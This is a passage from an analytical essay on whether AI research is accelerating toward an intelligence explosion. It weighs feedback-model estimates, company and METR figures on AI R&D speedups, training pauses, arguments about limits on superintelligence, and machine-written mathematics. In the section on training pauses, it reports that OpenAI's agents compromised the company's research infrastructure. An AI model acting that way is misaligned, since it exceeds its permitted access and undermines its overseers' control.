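If the product of the three quantities is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. The calculation measures the quality of AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first quantity is estimated at 1. The third is based on the past relationship between scores and computing power, which implies that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the product to reach 1, the second quantity must then be at least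 0.15, meaning that each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's whole research effort 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point is probably smaller. As of early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from using AI for engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a model about 16 points better made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The product is then between 0.5 and 0.6, so the feedback adds to progress but cannot sustain it alone.

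Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A person's gain on their own tasks also overstates the gain to research as a whole, which depends on computing power too. Both points put the true product further below 1. However, the product would be higher if most of the gain came recently instead of being spread evenly over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point is rising, and Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

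In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say that none of the evidence for a slowdown is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median probability that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records.

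### Acceleration from money and chips

AI progress can speed up even if β exceeds λ, as long as something other than software makes the research workforce grow faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely mainly on this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They write that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

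The feedback model gives a rough estimate of how much research this would take. Research effort that grows 5% a year increases about 130-fold in a century. Fitting that century of work into ten years also means doing it ten times as fast, which takes ten times as many researchers if λ is 1, or a hundred times as many if λ is 0.5. By the end of the decade, research effort would have to be 1,300 to 13,000 times today's level. If AI labour equalled all human research labour and then grew tenfold a year, it would pass the higher figure in a little over four years.

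So the forecast doesn't depend on λ exceeding β, but it does depend on investment in chips continuing to rise for years after AI reaches human ability. It is also about technology in general, where much of the research involves physical experiments. We can't conclude much from a very high growth rate alone while the total is still small.

Better AI could earn more money, which companies could spend on computing power and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their test, using a method that Davidson and his co-authors developed in 2026. The total has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If software feedback provides a little under 0.6, the loops that run through money would need to provide the remaining 0.4 or so. Nobody has measured these loops properly, and they work more slowly than software feedback because companies have to build data centres.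 According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors also found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Many processes accelerate for a while, but this acceleration would have to last until machines went from human-level to vastly greater intelligence, even though good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, and physical resources are finite. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and call continued hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising with the level already reached, a strong assumption. They note that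 in finite systems such growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite.

Ord replies that hardly anyone who uses these models expects them to hold indefinitely. Exponential growth describes a young animal population well, although every population eventually runs short of food or space. Likewise, AI progress could follow an accelerating curve for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability. Chalmers made a similar concession in 2010, suggesting that the argument needs gains in intelligence to produce further gains for only a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, as long as that is enough to reach superintelligence.

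The strength of this reply depends on λ − β. If the difference is 0.5, the pace rises tenfold after a 100-fold improvement in software, which would take about four years at the recent rate of tripling every year. The trend could plausibly hold that long. If the difference is 0.1, the same increase in pace requires a ten-billion-fold improvement, which would take about 21 years at that rate, and Thorstad's doubts seem to me much stronger in that case.

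Growth could also stop early if AI can improve only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that has two necessary stages, only one of which AI can improve. If each stage accounts for half the cost, eliminating the cost of one would at most double overall efficiency. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI research agents could therefore make rapid progress on whatever is easiest to test, then stall until they become equally good at the rest.

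### Two futures for the laboratory

The same estimates allow either kind of future for the hypothetical laboratory. Suppose its agents can do a researcher's whole job and its supply of chips stays fixed. Keeping λ at 0.5 and using a ratio of 1.5, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's range, gives a β of 0.33. Before the agents arrived, the laboratory's software doubled in efficiency once a year. If λ applies to labour and experiments together, as in Whitfill and Wu, the agents initially raise that pace by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

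In the first version, better software lets the chips run more agents but doesn't let them run more useful experiments. With σ at 0.8, each new batch of agents adds less than the one before. The first five doublings take about three years instead of five. By then the pace has slowed almost to what it was before the agents arrived, and it continues to fall.

In the second version, every improvement in efficiency also reduces the compute that experiments need by the same proportion. The full difference of 0.17 between λ and β applies, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. Five doublings take 15 to 18 months, and the whole series would finish in about three years if nothing interrupted it.

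The two versions of the laboratory have the same agents, chips and values of λ and β, and differ only in how the compute needed for a useful experiment changes. That depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones, which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates did not settle. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. They don't think anyone yet has the data to tell whether experiments have to grow that way.

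## Checking the estimate against AI research in 2025 and 2026

The laboratory's three- to fourfold gain in research output depends on agents that don't exist yet. But a forecaster can apply the same steps to the agents companies used in 2025 and 2026, then compare the answer with what happened.

We can check the estimate against the amount of work AI systems do, the finished output, and the progress in AI capability. Gains tend to shrink from each measure to the next. An agent can write code that nobody uses, and useful code can support an experiment that teaches its designers nothing.

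### The amount of machine work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on the amount of work. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than its staff's working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the total includes helpers that other agents start, and that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours. That is about one agent per researcher running day and night. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as three days of research output per human day, but running time doesn't measure output, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving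 the problem.

GPT-5's estimated speed on software tasks ranges from 2.8 times slower to 3.6 times faster than a person's. If OpenAI's agents worked at similar speeds, each researcher had the equivalent of roughly 1.1 to 11 digital workers, compared with 240 to 2,400 in the hypothetical laboratory.

Spending was closer to the laboratory's level. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day per researcher, compared with $19,000 at the laboratory, whose total bill is $19 million a day. OpenAI's minimum average works out to about $300 per agent-workday. An agent writing 100 tokens a second for eight hours would cost only $29 at the $10 per million tokens assumed for the laboratory. Newer models may cost more per token, and customers also pay for the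 text agents read. At OpenAI's apparent rate, the laboratory's annual bill would be nearer $70 billion than $7 billion, although a company running its own model pays less than the list price.

The median researcher's daily spending also rose from near zero in February to around $150 in June and about $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

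People still have to help the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This measure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people chose which ideas to pursue.

Agents aren't fully reliable on short tasks either. In a September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing an unaided success rate of 86% on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. At that rate, if failures were independent, an agent would complete a project of 20 such tasks without help only about 5% of the time.

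Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once, roughly three times the leading laboratories' combined staff. It also said that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the accuracy of the 26% figure depends on those ratings. Naam adds that on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

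All of these figures come from companies that sell the agents, and nobody outside those companies can verify them. I trust them as evidence that use grew several-fold within months, but I put less weight on the exact levels.

### From work to finished output

Code is the easiest output to count, but also one of the most misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as before, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the constraint inside the company as Claude wrote more, which Anthropic called a case of Amdahl's law.

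The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar drop across software development. In work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law can reproduce the gap. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, releases rise by 30% when coding was originally about 36% of the work. The remaining 64% would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. This split is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of how developers spend their time, and some of the extra code may have been worthless.

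Research output is harder to count than software releases. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Experiments are also only a step toward research results, and a researcher who runs twice as many but chooses them half as well may learn nothing more.

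Agents have become good at the engineering part of research. The Decoder describes a project that used coding agents to modernise scientific software, including MHCflurry, an immunology program. An attempt to move MHCflurry to a newer software library had failed in early 2025, which its developer blames on the models of the time. With newer models, the agents wrote the code while people defined the tests. The tests mattered a great deal. In one case, a statistical check caught a bug that earlier comparisons between old and new results had missed. Another program gave plausible results overall despite an incorrectly scaled correction factor.

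*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole research project, using two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers may have judged the results harshly because they had their own answers. Still, we would expect this outcome if agents had overtaken people at building experiments but not at deciding what an experiment proves.

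The Bun port, with its ready-made design and over a million automatic checks, had very little of that second kind of work.

### From output to progress in capability

More research output may still bring little progress if ideas are getting harder to find or the extra experiments are less valuable. In discussing its own figures, OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in agent use. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time.

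The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the longest public record. The top score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates chosen, with no obvious break when companies began using agents heavily. Five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete on METR's tests, according to an Epoch AI rule of thumb that Naam quotes. By that rule, a steady rise of 14 to 16 points a year means task length doubles roughly every four months.

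But steady growth is weak support for the idea that AI is speeding up AI research, and until November 2026 the best inside account also gave it little support. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

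METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since replaced that account as the best available. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

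The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

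Several things could make the true gain smaller. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

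Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. He says that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others speed up, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own. By his account, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training unaided.

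I think the report should still move a forecaster towards faster progress. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some informed people expected less acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration. But one company's gain on checkable tasks doesn't show that progress has doubled across the whole field, for which 1.4 times seems a better starting point.

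### Naam's reading of the same year

Naam thinks the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while in the draft calibration by Cunningham and colleagues it would need to be about twice as strong. Naam's case relies heavily on the difference between benchmarks and the tasks that researchers hand over to AI. The table gives the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time.

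| Basis of the figure | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Epoch AI's rule of thumb, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 hours |
| Epoch AI's rule of thumb, applied to GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |
| AI 2027's forecast for July 2026 | about 11 hours |
| OpenAI researchers' own tasks, July 2026 | about 15 minutes |

The time in the last row is 12 to 44 times shorter than those in the other rows. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is far too large for that alone to explain. In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation from METR's chart would predict. He blames a selection effect, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and most research can't be marked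 that way.

This is a good reason not to use benchmark task lengths to measure what agents can do alone in a laboratory. I'm less convinced by the trend. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate on delegated tasks can stay flat while ability rises. A two-hour task delegated in July may be much messier than one delegated in January. OpenAI also says that success rates generally rose between January and July for several task lengths.

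Naam and METR also disagree less than their headlines suggest. METR heard that the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assistance rather than from agents working alone. A researcher with five agents that each need help every 15 minutes can still get much more done than a researcher with none. Short stretches of unaided work are therefore compatible with a doubled pace, but they are evidence against the idea that companies are close to removing people from the process.

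His September claim that progress showed no sign of accelerating needs revising, at least for Anthropic, but his economic argument holds up better. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress is getting faster but each unit of it requires more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A company can double its pace for a while by spending much more, but that doesn't make the faster pace self-sustaining.

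### Running the laboratory's formulas on real figures

Anthropic's staff surveys make a rough test possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Suppose they were right, and AI multiplied research labour by 12 while computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. With computing power and labour weighted equally, the formulas used for the laboratory give these gains in research output:

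| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

The values in the worked example, 0.8 and 0.5, give 1.8, which is close to METR's estimate. If the pace has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7.

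I would give the match little weight. METR treats the survey answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered informal polls with little thought. If the true multiple were 6 instead of 12, the worked example's values would give 1.5. Almost every entry in the table also falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the comparison doesn't show whether σ is low or high. It does count against forecasts that assume a 12-fold gain in labour produces 12-fold progress.

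For OpenAI, adding 1.1 to 11 digital workers to each researcher gives a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 times with the same values. This assumes the agents can do anything a researcher does, which they can't, so the lower half of the range is more believable. The 1.4 figure for all developers' models falls within the range, though a range that wide could easily include it by chance.

Better measurements may not come soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

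### Whether the effects are still to come

People who expect much faster progress can reply that the effects of using agents take time to appear. OpenAI began using agents heavily only in the summer of 2026. Researchers need months to turn a better experiment into a better training method. The company then has to train a model with that method, and the public sees the model later still.

Infobae reports that an earlier Anthropic document, the technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Public scores therefore showed a slightly older and slower trend.

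The last few tasks that need a person can also cause a lag, because under Amdahl's law most of the gain arrives only when nearly everything is automated. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving famous problems three years later. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

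This reply can excuse any disappointing result unless it includes a date by which the gains should appear. Training runs take up to about three months, so models built with the help of the agents of summer 2026 should be public by the middle of 2027, even allowing several months for research and testing. If the top score on the Epoch index is still rising by only 14 to 16 points a year at the end of 2027, lag will be a poor explanation. A rise of 25 or 30 points a year would be strong evidence that Anthropic's doubling was real and had spread.

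Some people expect more than that. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation covers who leads the research, so estimating the pace would still require the discounts for crowding and computing power.

### Training pauses

Safety pauses make the record for 2026 harder to interpret, because they slow some work for reasons unrelated to what the technology can do. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which its models practise tasks during training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

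A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, so it could not by itself hide a doubling in the pace of progress. The actual loss may have been smaller, because researchers found other uses for the chips. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using around a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

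The chips may have been less useful on older models, and teams lost time moving their work. The larger fall in July was real but temporary, and in the weeks after it, much of the Astra computing was used to test safeguards. Even so, restricting one model evidently did little to reduce OpenAI's total training. A pause slows progress much more if it covers all of a company's leading models or lasts long enough for researchers to run out of good substitutes.

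Longer pauses could become a separate limit on progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Neither λ nor σ includes such delays, so a forecaster has to estimate them separately. Six months of pauses within a two-year forecast would cut the average pace by a quarter, which is more than the worked example's result changes when σ moves from 0.8 to 1 with the lower number of workers.

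## Judging how far beyond human ability machines could reach

The evidence on reach, or what machines could eventually do that people never could, comes mostly from theory and, since 2025, from mathematics.

### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. The workers in the hypothetical laboratory are fast and numerous, but nothing in its figures implies that any of them is cleverer than a good researcher.

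Whether speed and numbers can replace quality depends on whether one counts only what a system can do itself, which Bostrom calls its *direct reach*, or also what it can do by first building something better, which he includes in its *indirect reach*. He thinks the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a million fast engineers who can't solve a problem may still be able to design a machine that can.

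This assumes that human intelligence is enough to design a better kind of mind, given sufficient time. The same assumption looks false for other animals. A chimpanzee thinking a million times faster would almost certainly never discover algebra, and neither would a billion chimpanzees. Humans may have crossed a threshold beyond which time is all they need, but nobody has shown this.

History gives some reason to doubt that having more thinkers is enough to produce rare insights. A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* points out that Europe produced Newton when it had under 200 million people, in 1700, and Athens produced Aristotle in the fourth century BC with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Using four lists of major advances, he estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about the same factor by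 which the number of scientists rose.

Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments needed little more than a piece of graphene on a surface with a few wires attached, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several nearly perfect layers. Lists of major advances also tend to include only the most prominent results of each period, however much work supports them. The estimate does suggest that a thousand times as many researchers won't make a thousand times as many major advances, but for these reasons it doesn't show that the extra scientists added nothing.

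### Unlimited time and paper

According to an old argument, differences in quality of thought can't matter in the end, because a person with enough time, paper and instructions can carry out any computation. Alan Turing modelled his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and such a clerk could in principle do any calculation a digital computer does. If machine thought is computation, a person could reproduce all of it.

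In practice the clerk would be far too slow. Epoch AI's low estimate is that GPT-5 performs 100 billion operations for each token. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, the clerk would take about 32,000 years to produce a single token. She could also work through the model's arithmetic and end up with a correct proof without understanding what she wrote or learning any mathematics from it, because the skill is in the instructions, which somebody has to find first.

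Suppose the clerk has no instructions and looks for a proof by checking every possible text. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10<sup>1477</sup> texts of 1,000 characters. In the same time, a machine a million times faster than the clerk could search texts only about four characters longer. Splitting the search among a million copies of that machine would add about four more.

Capable minds avoid this kind of search by making good guesses about where to look, and in Genewein and colleagues' view, a higher-quality mind makes much better guesses. They give the example of chess programs, which search ahead, but far from exhaustively. They argue that the big gains in such fields come from searching more efficiently, for instance by learning which positions are worth exploring.

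The time-and-paper argument shows that people and machines share the same outer limit, but it is little help in predicting what either will find in a century. In a forecast, "however long it takes" has to mean a length of time that people could actually spend on a problem.

### DeepMind's yardstick

Genewein and colleagues set such a time limit when they define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years. The system must outperform them on virtually every kind of task and should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem, and no machine could outperform them.

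A large enough group of human-level machines could come close. If crowding slows machines and human experts equally, with a parallel exponent of 0.5, each group's speed grows with the square root of its size. To finish in one year what 30,000 experts would finish in ten, the machines would therefore need a hundred times as many workers, or 3 million. With the laboratory's higher count of 2.4 million digital workers, the work would take about 13 months, and with its lower count of 240,000, about three and a half years. These estimates assume that each worker is as good as an expert and that nobody has to wait for an experiment.

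On problems that need only thought, having many fast machines might nearly be enough to far exceed human ability, even if no single machine is a genius. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together count as superintelligent. They leave open which problems such groups could handle.

Nobody can run the test, because it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for a decade. It still helps in judging claims, because it distinguishes outperforming one expert from outperforming a whole field. A program that beats every individual mathematician could still achieve far less than mathematicians do together.

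### Whether tools free people from their biology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that people with tools are not bound by their biology, which is an objection to the argument's first step, that the brain keeps human thought within narrow bounds even when people have tools. People couldn't fly, see bacteria or multiply ten-digit numbers in a second until they built tools to do so. If AI is another such tool, its abilities add to human reach, and it is a mistake to compare it with an unaided brain. Genewein and colleagues cite the pair for the possibility that even human-level AI turns out to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or smartphones.

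The objection is right that a forecast will exaggerate the gap if it compares a 2030 machine with an unaided person of today, because people in 2030 will have the machine too.

How far a machine's results count as human ability depends on what the person still contributes. A microscope makes small things visible, and the biologist does the rest. An AI system that designs a drug, plans the trials and interprets the results leaves its user little to do except approve. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of superintelligence based on this difference: a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case for calling the combined result human ability while people with machines can do more than machines alone, but once a system meets that definition, the label is mostly a matter of words.

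People who use tools also have to take in the results. Someone who reads 300 words a minute and keeps about four chunks of information in mind can't follow an explanation that requires considering ten thousand facts at once. Better summaries will help with many such explanations, but possibly not all.

### Whether human limits were an advantage

Griffiths and Lawrence suggest that people think well partly because they are limited. Griffiths traces several human abilities and practices to these limits, including quick learning, the use of subgoals, language, teaching and the institutions that build up knowledge over generations. A machine with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals. Griffiths reports that Go experts found some moves by AI programs alien because they couldn't identify any goal behind them. The programs chose those moves for a small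 expected advantage many steps later.

Lawrence expresses the idea as the ratio of how much a mind processes internally to how much it can take in or send out. The usual estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. On that estimate, a person speaking at 39 bits a second performs about 26 trillion operations for every bit spoken. An H100 chip with a one-gigabit connection performs about a million for every bit sent. By this measure, a person has far more reason than the chip does to work out what is worth saying.

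The weak results of current models on learning patterns from long texts fit this explanation, though they fit others too.

But developers can impose limits on machines by restricting a model's training data, its memory or the length of its messages, and by rewarding it for brief explanations. Training already imposes one severe limit. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and at 2 bits per weight it can store about 810 billion bits, or one bit for every 19 tokens. It can't have memorised most of its training data, so to predict text well it must have learned regularities. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more closely when they face the same constraints. His argument is about how human thinking came about, and it doesn't show that machines can't develop similar thinking in another way.

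### Whether machines can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, gives a more direct reason why machine ability might have a ceiling. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, cell and price. His hypothesis, which the report calls the *abstraction barrier*, is that a system trained mainly on such text may recombine human concepts with enormous speed and memory without ever finding a fundamentally new one.

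Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) gives the philosophical basis for the proposed barrier to discovery. He argues that physical processes are continuous and become computation only when someone decides which states count as which symbols. He thinks only an agent that has experiences can make this decision. But the paper concerns consciousness, and the barrier to discovery is an additional claim, because a reader could accept the paper's conclusion and still think that an unconscious program can discover useful concepts.

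The DeepMind report supports this with a thought experiment in which a modern model trains on just as many tokens, all limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or any theory of gravity or electromagnetism to build on.

That is probably true, but no person of 1600 could have done it either. It took human society three centuries and many experiments. A fair test would give the model instruments, time and the ability to learn from its results, and would compare it with the whole of science. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a narrower test of whether an AI system given what Einstein knew in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that AI systems at the time clearly could not.

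AlphaGo Zero is partial evidence against the barrier, because it went beyond what humans had learned about Go without seeing any human games. But its designers gave it the board, the pieces and the definition of winning. In most sciences, deciding what the basic objects are is the hard part. Genewein and colleagues note that large groups of systems might still go well beyond human level even if the barrier held each one near it. Any new concepts would need checking against the physical world, which would take time.

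### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and they can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. If machines are going to go beyond human ability by thinking alone, we should see it first in mathematics.

The early claims that AI had solved open math problems were poorly supported. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, didn't know about. His site listed a problem as "open" if he wasn't aware of a solution.

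Results improved quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It then presents ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists geometry, coding theory and lattice cryptography among the fields involved.

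Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens for all ten solutions would cost customers roughly $2,000. At $10 per million tokens, that is about 20 million tokens per problem, or the equivalent of 2.5 to 25 days of a person's work by the conversion used for the laboratory. The figure seems to leave out problems the model tried and failed to solve. Even so, it suggests that some long-standing problems were open mainly because no capable person had spent a month on the right approach.

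The largest single effort came in September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a machine-written proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with the flow becoming infinitely intense after a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. Genewein and colleagues say the result covers the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

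According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. Each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second, only five times as fast as a person thinks, so the number of agents mattered more than their speed. By the same conversion as before, the agents did 70 to 700 years of human work in under four days, but that is a tiny fraction of the 300,000 working years in DeepMind's yardstick.

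The agents also had human work to build on, and people disagree about how much. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been studying a related problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation were true, the result would be weaker evidence of what the agents could find unaided.

### What has been verified since October

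On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, and that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The claims include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics.

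Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean by late November, which lets a computer check every step. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of them to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and worries mainly about the results without a Lean version.

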